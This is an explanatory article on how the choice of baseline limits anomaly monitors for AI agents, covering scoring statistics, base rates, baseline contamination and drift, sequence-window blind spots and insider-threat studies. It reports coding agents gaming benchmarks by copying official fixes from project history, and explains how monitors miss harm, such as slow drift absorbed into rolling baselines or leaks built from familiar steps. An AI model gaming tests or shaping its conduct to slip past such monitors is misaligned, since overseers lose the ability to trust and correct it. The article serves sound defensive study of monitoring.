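# How the choice of a "normal" baseline decides what anomaly-based AI monitors can catch

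## What is an anomaly monitor, and what does it mean by "normal"?

An anomaly monitor is a program that compares new behaviour with earlier examples and flags whatever differs too much from them. Such programs look for fraudulent payments, network break-ins and failing machinery. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, for example to open files, run commands or send messages. The earlier examples, or a statistical distribution fitted to them, form the monitor's *baseline*, or *reference set*. "Normal" here means only that a session resembles the baseline, so a session can be normal even if everyone who read its log would object to it.

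### Why look for the unusual at all?

People who already know what a kind of misbehaviour looks like have more direct tools than an anomaly monitor. They can write a rule against it, train a classifier on labelled examples, or describe it to a second language model that judges each transcript. But these methods require someone to have identified the misbehaviour first, and there are no examples to label of a kind that nobody has seen yet.

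*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a case from SWE-bench, a test in which coding agents repair known faults in real software. Some agents ran `git log`, which lists a project's recorded changes, found the official repair and copied it. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge one such action, it rated the action as unsuspicious, "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it the report describing the exploit. The researchers argue that nobody can count on a judge to catch a category of problem it has not been primed for, though they do not claim that language-model judges will always be this weak.

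Their own tool compares groups of agents and highlights actions that one group performs much more often than the others, so it doesn't need a list of offences. A human reader still has to judge the results, because many of the highlighted patterns are legitimate differences in strategy. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the test's makers have removed from a project, the tool highlighted a cluster of history-browsing commands from the model MiniMax-M2.5. The original code was still in the project's history, and the agent had copied it. After the maintainers blocked this, the model's score dropped from 50.0% to 18.8%.

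Computer security divided the work the same way in the 1980s. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, traces the division to a handful of early works, including Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model. Signature detection searches logs for traces of acts already listed as undesirable. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine, and the first such systems learned what was usual automatically. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which Scarfone and Mell (2007) wrote for the US standards agency NIST, illustrates the difference. A signature that matches an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe" will miss the same malware if it is renamed "freepics2.exe". A profile of a computer's normal activity can reveal malware that nobody has catalogued, for instance because the infected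 machine starts sending large numbers of e-mails. Axelsson also notes a weakness that persists today, which is that an attacker can gradually get the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

### The parts of a monitor

Every anomaly monitor has a reference set, features, a score and a threshold. The reference set contains the examples that serve as the baseline for normal behaviour. It is called a *trusted set* if someone has checked, or is prepared to assume, that the examples show acceptable behaviour. Features are the measurements the monitor takes from each case. They may be as simple as the number of files opened or as opaque as several thousand numbers from inside a neural network. The *anomaly score* combines the features into one number that measures how far the case is from the baseline, and the monitor flags every case whose score exceeds the *threshold*.

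A classifier trained on named misbehaviour needs examples of both good and bad behaviour. It learns to separate the two, and the bad examples determine which differences matter. An anomaly monitor has only examples of normal behaviour, so a departure from them in any direction raises the score. An agent that checks its work with unusual care may score as high as one that is unusually reckless.

Suppose the only feature is the number of files an agent opens in a session, and one agent opens 400. Across the whole organisation, agents open an average of 50 files per session, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 40. The new session is (400 − 50) / 40 = 8.75 standard deviations above the average, and any sensible threshold would flag it. If the reference set instead contains only agents that migrate data between systems, the average is 350 files and the standard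 deviation is 100. The same session is then (400 − 350) / 100 = 0.5 standard deviations above the average, which is unremarkable.

The agent's conduct is the same in both calculations. Narrowing the baseline can also make an otherwise unremarkable session look suspicious. A session with 60 files is a quarter of a standard deviation from the average for all agents, but 2.9 standard deviations below the average for migration agents. Neither baseline shows whether the agent was allowed to open those files, because a file count contains no information about permission.

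### From features to a score

Most monitors use many features at once, and features tend to move together. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for this:

D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

x is the list of feature values for the new case and μ is the list of their averages over the reference set, so x − μ is the difference for each feature. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies among the reference cases and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, shrinks differences in directions where the reference cases vary a lot and magnifies them where the reference cases hardly vary. The raised T turns the column of differences into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number, and the square root puts that number in units of standard deviations. With one feature, the formula reduces to the calculation for the 400 files.

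Suppose sessions that open more files also tend to make more tool calls, with a correlation of 0.9. A session that is two standard deviations above average on both counts has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1. A session that is two standard deviations above average on files and two below on tool calls has a distance of about 8.9. Each feature alone is equally unusual in both sessions, but the second distance is larger because the reference set almost never contains sessions that combine many opened files with few tool calls.

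*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this distance to the internal features of image classifiers. *Out-of-distribution* inputs come from a different source than the reference examples. The paper gave each class of image its own centre μ and measured an input's distance to the nearest one, so "normal" consisted of many separate clusters. In one test, a network trained on one collection of photographs was shown images from another. With the threshold set so that 95% of the familiar images passed, the method caught 90.9% of the foreign images, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used the same distance for mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags cases where a model reaches its output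 by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks ordinary.

A distance does not translate directly into a rate of false alarms. File counts cannot fall below zero, so with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 40 their distribution must be lopsided, and the familiar percentages of the bell curve do not hold. The *conformal p-value* gets around the problem by using ranks:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

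where n is the number of reference cases. If 4 of 999 reference sessions score at least as high as the new session, p is 5 / 1,000, or 0.005. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, write the formula for scores on which low values are the suspicious ones, but the logic is the same. A new case from the same source as the reference cases is equally likely to land at any rank among them. So a monitor that flags every case with p of 0.01 or less will flag, on average, at most 1% of the cases that really do come from that source, however crude or complicated the score may be.

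The guarantee holds only if whoever builds the monitor fits the score on one part of the reference data and computes the ranks on another, because a case that helped shape the baseline tends to look closer to it than a new case would. The reference cases and the new one must also be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged. *ConfHit* (2026) places the same requirement on this p-value. A steady trend over time violates it. Bates and colleagues add that the 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the reference sets a team might have collected. A team with an unlucky set can see a higher rate indefinitely, so Bates and colleagues construct a stricter p-value for users who need assurance about the one set they have.

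The reference set also has to be large enough. The smallest p the formula can return is 1 / (n + 1), so with 64 reference cases p never falls below about 1.5%, and a monitor with a 1% cut-off would never flag anything. The theorem doesn't cover how many bad cases the monitor will catch. Its definition of "normal" is "from the same source as the reference data", so any misbehaviour in that source counts as normal.

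### Reading outputs and reading activations

An *output monitor* reads what a system writes or does, including the logs of its tool calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes one that uses only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls. It is limited to these data because whoever deploys an agent can collect them at the network gateway but often cannot obtain the agent's detailed prompts or reasoning. An *activation monitor* reads the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it works, so it requires access to the model itself.

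In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built both kinds and compared them on the same runs. They tried to detect silent failures, in which an agent leaves a task unfinished but raises no error and ends the conversation politely. The agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and the final state of the database determined whether a run had succeeded.

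The trusted set contained only successful runs. For the activation monitor, the researchers recorded the network's internal state at each step, just before the agent acted. They measured how many standard deviations each of the state's 4,096 numbers lay from its trusted average, then combined these distances into one score per step. Each run received the score of its highest-scoring step. This method is essentially a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. That simplification is hard to avoid because a full covariance matrix for 4,096 features has more than eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few dozen successful runs. The researchers set the threshold at the score that 10% of trusted runs exceed. The output monitor measured how far a run's text lay from the average trusted text.

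To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Over 660 runs, the activation monitor reached 0.787 and the text monitor 0.551. Part of this advantage came from the length of the runs. When Naagarajan and Streif removed what length alone could explain, the activation monitor fell to 0.679. On failures with no tool error to reveal them, it scored 0.624.

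The text monitor's weakness depended on which model played the customer. In a separate set of runs, with GPT-4o as the customer, it scored 0.805. With a different customer model and the same agent settings, it scored 0.547, while the activation monitor went from 0.781 to 0.810. Half of every transcript is the customer's words, so the text baseline included the customer's habits as well as the agent's.

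Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors on internal features and found none that worked across all their models and tasks, so we can't conclude that activations are the better source in general. Naagarajan and Streif also faced a more basic problem, because only one family of models succeeded at the customer-service tasks often enough to supply a trusted set.

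### What rarity does to a good monitor

The *detection rate* is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable cases that it flags. A reviewer cares most about the share of flagged cases that are bad, which depends on both rates and on how common misbehaviour is.

Imagine 1,000,000 agent sessions, 100 of them bad, and a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the bad sessions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 acceptable ones, which is 9,999. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Lowering the false alarm rate changes the picture quickly:

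| False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. Even if a monitor caught all 100 bad sessions with a 1% false alarm rate, only 1% of its flags would be correct.

Axelsson made this argument for computer networks, using the example of a hypothetical site that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that never misses needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If the detection rate drops to 70% and the false alarm rate stays the same, the share of genuine alarms falls only to 58%. Axelsson expected staff to stop responding long before the alarms became too numerous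 to check, though the evidence came from studies of operators in power stations and paper mills.

Axelsson also concedes that his calculations apply less well to anomaly detection than to signature detection. An anomaly system may be meant to detect the use of a stolen identity, which appears across many records. A monitor that scores whole sessions or accounts tests far fewer benign cases for each malicious one, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

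AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, because it compares one bad case with one acceptable case. In Naagarajan and Streif's test, about nine runs in ten were failures, the reverse of what most operators would hope for. They conclude that where failures are rare, such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace that review. Mallen and colleagues point out that the monitor's alarm threshold should depend on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, and organisations may not have worked that out. At workshops that NIST (2026) held on monitoring deployed AI systems, participants said it was often unclear what exactly to monitor, and unclear what the plan was once an anomaly turned up.

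### Three ways a baseline goes wrong

The formulas above all take the reference set as given, but it can fail in three ways. Scarfone and Mell had described all three for network security by 2007.

*Poor selection* means that the reference examples do not represent the behaviour a new case should be compared with. Scarfone and Mell's example is a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the monitor's training period lasts only a week or two, the job may not run during that time, and it then triggers an alert when it first does. The opposite error is to choose a reference set so broad or ill-matched that harmful behaviour counts as normal.

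*Contamination* is misbehaviour in the reference set, usually expressed as a fraction of the examples. The monitor then gives lower anomaly scores to bad cases that resemble the contaminating ones. Scarfone and Mell call the accidental inclusion of malicious activity a common problem with anomaly-based products. Administrators can sometimes remove such activity from a profile, but only the part they know is malicious.

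*Drift* is change over time in the behaviour, tasks or users being monitored. A *fixed baseline* is frozen at one date, so it gradually stops matching current work and needs periodic rebuilding. A *rolling baseline* is continually updated with recent data, so it adapts to drift, but it also adapts to misconduct. An attacker who starts with a small amount of malicious activity and increases it slowly enough can have all of it absorbed into the baseline.

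## Which misbehaviour can a given baseline not reveal?

Rare sessions can be harmless and common ones harmful, so a monitor that measures only rarity faces four cases:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the baseline | Passes correctly (an agent edits source code) | Passes unnoticed (an agent copies the official repair, as many others do) |
| Rare in the baseline | Triggers a false alarm (a yearly data migration) | Triggers a correct alarm (an agent deletes its own logs) |

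Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 sessions, of which 320 are harmful. In 300 of these the agent does something common, and in the other 20 something rare. Another 180 sessions are rare but harmless. A monitor that measured rarity perfectly would flag 200 sessions, only 20 of them harmful, and would miss 94% of the harmful sessions. Better statistics would not help, because the monitor already measures rarity without error.

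If misbehaviour went unnoticed in the reference data, it may be common enough there to look normal. Even with a trusted set that contains no misbehaviour, the monitor misses harmful sessions that resemble acceptable ones on the features it measures.

### Rare compared with what?

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly by means of two distributions. The first, Q, is the source of the normal data. The second, µ, is one that the designer of the monitor chooses. They take h(x), the density of Q relative to µ at the case x, and count x as anomalous if

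h(x) ≤ ρ

where ρ is a fixed level. When cases fall into a few types, h is simply a type's frequency in the normal data divided by its frequency under µ. Steinwart and colleagues call µ the "reference distribution", but it has nothing to do with the reference set, so "comparison distribution" is a clearer name.

Imagine three types of session, A, B and C, and two possible choices of µ:

| Type | Frequency in the baseline | Ratio if µ is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Ratio if µ is (0.5, 0.495, 0.005) |
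|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2 |

With the even comparison and a level of 0.1, the monitor flags only type C. With the uneven comparison and a level of 0.5, it flags only type B, although B is nine times as common as C. No level would make the second monitor flag C without also flagging A and B, because C now has the highest ratio.

The choice of µ is an assumption about what anomalies look like. Steinwart and colleagues make this precise by treating the problem as a classification task. They mix real sessions with artificial ones drawn from µ, in the proportion 1 to ρ, and ask which source each session came from. The best possible classifier attributes sessions with h below ρ to µ. With ρ at 0.5, two-thirds of the mixture is real. Real sessions of type B then make up 0.09 × 2/3 = 0.06 of the mixture and artificial ones 0.495 ×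 1/3 = 0.165, so a type B session is probably artificial. A type C session has an 80% chance of being real. Anyone who picks the uneven µ is in effect assuming that misbehaviour takes form B about half the time and form C almost never.

That bet could be reasonable if, for instance, type C is a backup job that cannot change anything, but many designers never notice they are making it. Steinwart and colleagues point out that several popular methods, such as nearest-neighbour density estimates and mixtures of bell curves, implicitly make µ uniform. The Mahalanobis distance does too, because ranking cases by their distance from one centre is the same as ranking them by the density of a fitted bell curve. Steinwart and colleagues accept that a uniform µ may seem sensible to someone with no further knowledge.

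### A change of units can change the anomalies

A uniform distribution depends on the units of measurement, so it isn't neutral. Suppose 30% of baseline sessions last between 1 and 10 minutes and 70% last between 10 and 100 minutes. In minutes, the short sessions span a range of 9 and have an average density of 0.3 / 9 = 0.033, while the long ones span a range of 90 and have an average density of 0.7 / 90 = 0.008. A monitor that flags low densities would therefore flag the long sessions. If the monitor uses the base-10 logarithm of the duration instead, each range has a width of 1 and the densities become 0.3 and 0.7. It would then flag the short sessions, even though the sessions are the same and either measurement can be converted into the other.

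Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how far this can go. For a single feature, the rule is

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

where f is the rescaling and f′(x) is its slope at x. Density falls where the rescaling stretches the data and rises where it squeezes them together. With several features, a measure of how the rescaling changes volumes (the Jacobian determinant) takes the place of the slope. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for practically any ranking of the cases, some reversible rescaling produces densities in that order, and it has to alter only one feature. With two or more features, a rescaling can even exchange the densities of one ordinary case and one anomaly while the overall distribution stays exactly as it was. Perfect knowledge of the density, from unlimited data, therefore does not identify the anomalies.

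Le Lan and Dinh agree that people rarely rescale features to fool a monitor, but they also give an example that uses ordinary pixel values. In an artificial image, nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. Most viewers would presumably pick out the white pixels. A density-based detector flags only the dark grey ones, because the white pixels all have nearly the same value while the black ones spread over a volume a thousand times as large, which gives the two groups the same density. Misbehaviour that makes up a thousandth of a baseline could escape detection for the same reason if it consists of the same few commands every time.

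The proof does not carry over directly to discrete data such as tool calls, but Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of categories has a similar effect there. If a log records every file access as "read file", reading a password file appears as common as reading a manual. If every file path counts as a separate event, almost every session contains something new.

Ratios like Steinwart and colleagues' h do not depend on the units, because rescaling the data multiplies both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh consider such ratios promising, but anyone who uses one has to guess how the anomalies are distributed.

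The best-known failure of a density-based detector came a few years earlier, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a model that assigns a likelihood to every possible image on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a likelier image, new photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. The model therefore rated the house numbers as much likelier than the kind of image it was trained on. The same happened with a model trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other model designs. It did not happen when a model trained on house numbers was tested on animals and vehicles.

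Researchers disagree about the cause of such failures. Le Lan and Dinh attribute them to the unstated assumption that low density means an image is anomalous. They also discuss a rival explanation, that the two kinds of image never overlap and the models estimated the densities badly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a diffusion transformer, a newer type of image generator, can also fail completely as a detector.

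### Sequences longer than the window

For monitors that compare sequences of actions, the length of the sequences they compare also matters. *Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) examines this in stide, an intrusion detector that slides a fixed-length window along a program's calls to the operating system. During training, stide stores every sequence that appears in the window. Afterwards, it reports a mismatch whenever the window contains a sequence it has not stored.

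Suppose the same method monitors an AI agent with a window of two, and the baseline contains two kinds of session:

- open customer record, write summary, save to ticket
- read public web page, write summary, send external e-mail

An agent opens a customer record, writes a summary and e-mails it to someone outside the company. Opening a record and then writing a summary is familiar from one kind of normal session, and writing a summary and then e-mailing it is familiar from another, so a monitor that checks two calls at a time finds nothing new. A window of three would catch the leak. But if the agent also translates the summary before going on, both in the leak and in the two kinds of normal session, the leak is four calls long. Every run of three calls in it is then familiar, and only a window of four reveals it.

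Tan and Maxion call this a *minimal foreign sequence*, a sequence that never occurs in the baseline although every shorter piece of it does. A short window misses only these sequences. A new sequence spanning 500 calls is still easy to catch if it includes one unfamiliar pair, such as opening a customer record and immediately sending an external e-mail.

Tan and Maxion tested this by injecting minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols into artificial data and trying windows of two to fifteen. Stide detected a sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence. They also explained an old puzzle about why stide needed a window of at least six to detect real attacks on a mail program in every recording. In one recording, the shortest minimal foreign sequence was six calls long (fork, connect, close, close, connect, open), whereas every other recording contained one of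 length two. Tan and Maxion caution that nobody had shown that the attack itself produced those six calls. Too little training data could also explain why they looked new.

A second detector in the study estimated how probable each call was, given the ones before it. It caught all the injected sequences even with a short window, but Tan and Maxion had built those sequences from rare pieces. In the leaked summary, every pair of consecutive calls is routine, so a detector that uses only the previous call would miss it too.

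A team cannot work out the right window length from its baseline, because the foreign sequences are by definition not in it. A very long window takes more computing power, which is the only drawback Tan and Maxion mention, but it also makes many more harmless sessions look new unless the baseline is enormous. This is because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. With 20 tools, there are 400 possible pairs of calls and 64 million possible sequences of six.

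### Features learned for another purpose

An activation monitor uses features that a neural network learned for its own task. Li and colleagues argue that this undermines a whole family of detectors. Distance-based detectors test whether an input's features differ from those of the training data, while confidence-based detectors test whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to choose. But users of both want to know whether the input comes from a different source, which is a separate question.

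Their simplest experiment used a network that could tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two groups overlapped almost completely in the network's feature space. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Similar failures occurred with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples as normal, detectors based on the model's confidence also accepted over 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and over 92% from another. The second dataset is the stronger illustration, because the first poses much the same task as the training data, so accepting its examples is not necessarily a mistake in practice.

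Li and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors. They trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier, on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. If the oracle cannot separate the two groups, the features probably lack the necessary information. If the oracle succeeds where the Mahalanobis distance fails, the information is present but other features obscure it. In four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the second problem was substantial. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset made the detector worse on others. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is a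 little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one cannot.

A more accurate model of the normal data does not necessarily improve detection either. Li and colleagues give an example with one feature, in which normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the normal data is centred on 0, and ranking cases by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 ranks the highest values as the most anomalous, which gives about 0.92. The wrong model does better because the unfamiliar values happen to be mostly higher than the normal ones, which cannot be learned from the normal data alone.

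Some failures in this literature come from benchmark errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that the supposedly unfamiliar images in one benchmark included a class the model had trained on. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. On different tests from Li and colleagues', the paper still found the same kind of gap between an oracle and detectors with no examples of the unfamiliar class.

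### When are normal examples enough?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat the question as a problem in learning theory. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of normal and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, because nobody knows in advance which pair will occur.

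The first obstacle is overlap between the logs of normal and misbehaving sessions. Suppose all misbehaving sessions produce a kind of log that 20% of normal sessions also produce, and let π be the share of all sessions that misbehave. Passing this kind of log causes errors in a share π of sessions, and flagging it causes errors in a share 0.2 × (1 − π), so flagging is better when π exceeds one-sixth. But no algorithm can learn π or which kind of log to suspect from a reference set of normal sessions, so none can reliably choose the better policy. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap makes detection unlearnable under broad conditions, and they obtain similar results when success is measured by AUROC.

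Detection can be impossible even without overlap. A finite reference set always leaves gaps between its examples, and a new case in a gap may be normal work that nobody recorded or the first instance of something bad. Fang and colleagues prove a result of this type for detectors of limited complexity, a class that includes ordinary neural networks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, place no limit on the detector's complexity and let the number of examples it needs vary between distributions. They show that a lack of overlap still does not guarantee that detection is possible, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

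Garov and Chaudhuri also identify conditions under which detection is possible. Suppose every bad case lies more than a known distance τ from every possible normal case. A monitor can then pass a new case if it lies within τ of a reference example and flag it otherwise. This rule never passes a bad case, and its false alarms become rarer as the reference set grows. Detection is also possible without a fixed gap if the two groups do not overlap and the density of at least one of them changes smoothly enough. If the normal cases occupy a region of bounded size, the team can know in advance how many examples will suffice.

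Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They warn that it may not be when the two are similar, and they consider a theory of that harder case an open problem. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. Misconduct by an AI agent will often fall into the harder case. A leaked summary, for example, involves the same tools and much the same text as a legitimate one.

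### Does a good representation solve the problem?

A defender of anomaly monitors could reply that impossibility theorems cover distributions that never occur in practice. A large network trained on varied material might represent theft or deception so differently from honest work that harmful sessions land far from the baseline without any special effort. There is some support for this. Lee and colleagues' distance method caught most foreign photographs. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pre-training generally improves detection. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have convenient properties, such as a gap between normal and anomalous examples.

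Larger networks help, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on a difficult test with unfamiliar classes of photograph. Even the largest, trained on internet-scale data, had an error of over 5% that they attribute to features that do not distinguish familiar classes from unfamiliar ones. The best detector also remained well behind the oracle. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that once a model is reasonably accurate at its own task, training it to be more accurate does not reliably improve detection and can make detection worse. The particular pairing of model and detector accounted for over 20% of the variation in performance, so a team cannot assume that a detector that worked on one model will work on its successor.

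A representation can also contain too much information. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, found very expressive representations that missed even simple anomalies. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) explains the trade-off with pictures of birds. If the odd bird differs in beak length, the features have to include beak length, but every additional attribute makes the detector less sensitive to that difference.

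Irrelevant features can make harmful sessions much harder to detect. Suppose harmful sessions are on average four standard deviations above normal on one feature and no different on any other, and all the features are independent and follow bell curves. A Mahalanobis distance that uses only the relevant feature has an AUROC above 0.99. With 199 irrelevant features added, the AUROC drops to about 0.71. With 4,096 features in total, the number in Naagarajan and Streif's activation monitor, it is about 0.55. The harmful sessions are still just as extreme on the relevant feature, but random variation in the other features obscures the difference.

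A detector can also miss a strange object because it does not look like anything the model has learned to use. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on images with foreign marks, some of which looked similar to the region the model relies on for its task. For ink marks, one method had an AUROC of 0.82 when the mark resembled that region and 0.56 when it did not. For colour charts, the same method scored about 0.60 either way.

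Good benchmark scores can mislead. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes earlier analyses of a test in which familiar and unfamiliar objects came from different collections of images. One detector's advantage largely disappeared when both came from the same collection, which suggests it had been detecting differences between the collections, much as run length had helped Naagarajan and Streif's activation monitor.

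Most of this evidence comes from images, and a language model's representation of its own conduct may prove more useful. Still, the reply is convincing only for misbehaviour that differs from the baseline on features that the monitor weights enough. A team cannot check that with normal sessions alone. It needs examples of the misbehaviour or a definite idea of what it would look like. Steinwart and colleagues express the same kind of assumption through µ. To catch the leaked summary with a short window, for example, someone would have to think of recording whether text from a customer record ends up in an external e-mail.

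## Should an agent be compared with its own past, its peers, an earlier version or its assigned task?

Companies faced this choice well before they had AI agents, when they began searching their computer logs for employees who steal data or sabotage systems. These employees have valid passwords and permission to open most of the files involved, so single actions rarely look wrong. An analyst has to ask whether the actions are unusual for this person, this job or this week, and the answers can differ.

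### A test on one company's real records

In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues describe PRODIGAL, a prototype they built for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Monitoring software in a company of about 5,500 people recorded logins, file accesses, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing, about 5.5 million actions a day. The researchers condensed these records into over 100 features, such as the number of file events on removable drives or the ratio of web uploads to downloads.

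An independent red team, a group that plays the attacker, wrote misconduct scenarios based on case studies of real insiders and superimposed them on the records of employees in suitable jobs. The inserted activity affected about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of *user-days* (one person's activity on one day). The PRODIGAL team learned which activity had been inserted only after it had produced its results.

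Everything the employees had really done counted as legitimate, so if PRODIGAL had caught a real thief, that would have counted as a false alarm. Senator and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that malicious insiders are rare in the organisation, which is plausible. But Goldberg, Young and colleagues concede in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* that they could not measure the true false alarm rate because they had no ground truth for the real records.

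The team ran 484 experiments on records from September and October 2012. The best detector of malicious user-days reached an AUROC of 0.979. Among the 50 highest-ranked user-days, PRODIGAL achieved a *lift* of up to 65, meaning malicious cases were up to 65 times as common there as in the data overall. At a base rate of 0.08%, a lift of 65 amounts to two or three malicious user-days in the top 50, whereas a random 50 would nearly always contain none.

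### Which baseline worked best?

Senator and colleagues compared each feature with one of several baselines before scoring anything. Comparing a value with the same user's other days shows which days are unusual for that person. Comparing it with everyone's values on the same day removes changes that affect the whole company, and comparing it with the user's group shows how the user differs from colleagues. The researchers report that percentiles within the user's own days gave the best results.

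Their best detector then trained a classifier to tell real user-days from artificial ones. It made each artificial day by drawing every feature separately from that feature's own distribution, so the values were individually ordinary but combined at random. In Steinwart and colleagues' terms, these artificial days are the comparison distribution µ, and the detector detects unusual combinations. Combinations mattered a great deal. When the team dropped the 29 features that varied least, which an analyst would probably have discarded first, the AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.793.

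The September results give a less tidy picture of the baselines. There were 98 malicious user-days that month, and the table shows how many of them each approach placed near the top of its ranking:

| Comparison | AUROC | Found in top 50 | Found in top 500 | Found in top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, user's own days | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Classifier, all users on the same day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
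| Detector designed for a ring of thieves | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

A security team that can investigate 5,000 user-days a month would do best to compare each person with their own past. A team that can investigate only 500 would find almost seven times as many malicious days by comparing people with one another on the same day than with that method. It would find even more with the third detector, which has the lowest AUROC. A detector's AUROC improves when it ranks even its lowest-scoring malicious days above the average innocent day, but this is of little use to analysts who can't investigate that far down the list.

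### Writing down who is compared with whom

The detector for a ring of thieves was built with a visual language for specifying such detectors, which Young, Goldberg and colleagues introduced in *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities*. The analyst draws a diagram of connected components and labels each one with the entities it scores (single users or groups), the period it covers and, where needed, a baseline population with its own time range. A symbol specifies the kind of comparison. A *cross-sectional* baseline compares an entity with others in the same period, a *longitudinal* baseline compares it with itself in other periods, and a *simultaneous* baseline compares it with all entities and periods in the baseline at once. For instance, an analyst can look for users whose daily behaviour this month differs from their own, or from that of colleagues in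 the same role, over the previous six months.

The ring of thieves shows why this flexibility is useful. Its leader recruits colleagues so that each steals only a few files and no individual count stands out. The diagram therefore adds each user's file activity to that of the people they exchange instant messages with. It converts the totals into ratios, so that large and small groups of contacts are comparable, and scores them against users whose file use fits a manager's profile. It also counts suspicious phrases in the messages.

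This detector did well partly because the red team's main scenario, in which three insiders stole intellectual property to found a company, closely resembled the one it was designed to detect. It completely ignored 33 user-days that did not fit its assumptions. A detector for unusual web use did poorly, partly because the scenarios involved hardly any web activity. Its AUROC was 0.477 in one month and 0.507 in the other.

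Four more detectors scored each user's activity over a whole month. The team ran them on raw counts and again on counts converted into a measure of how unusual they were within the company:

| Detector | September, raw | September, converted | October, raw | October, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross Prediction (predicts each feature from the others) | 0.287 | 0.872 | 0.388 | 0.833 |
| RIDE (tests how easily a classifier singles a user out) | 0.892 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.981 |
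| Mixture of bell curves | 0.940 | 0.780 | 0.900 | 0.881 |
| Ensemble of such mixtures | 0.970 | 0.787 | 0.970 | 0.906 |

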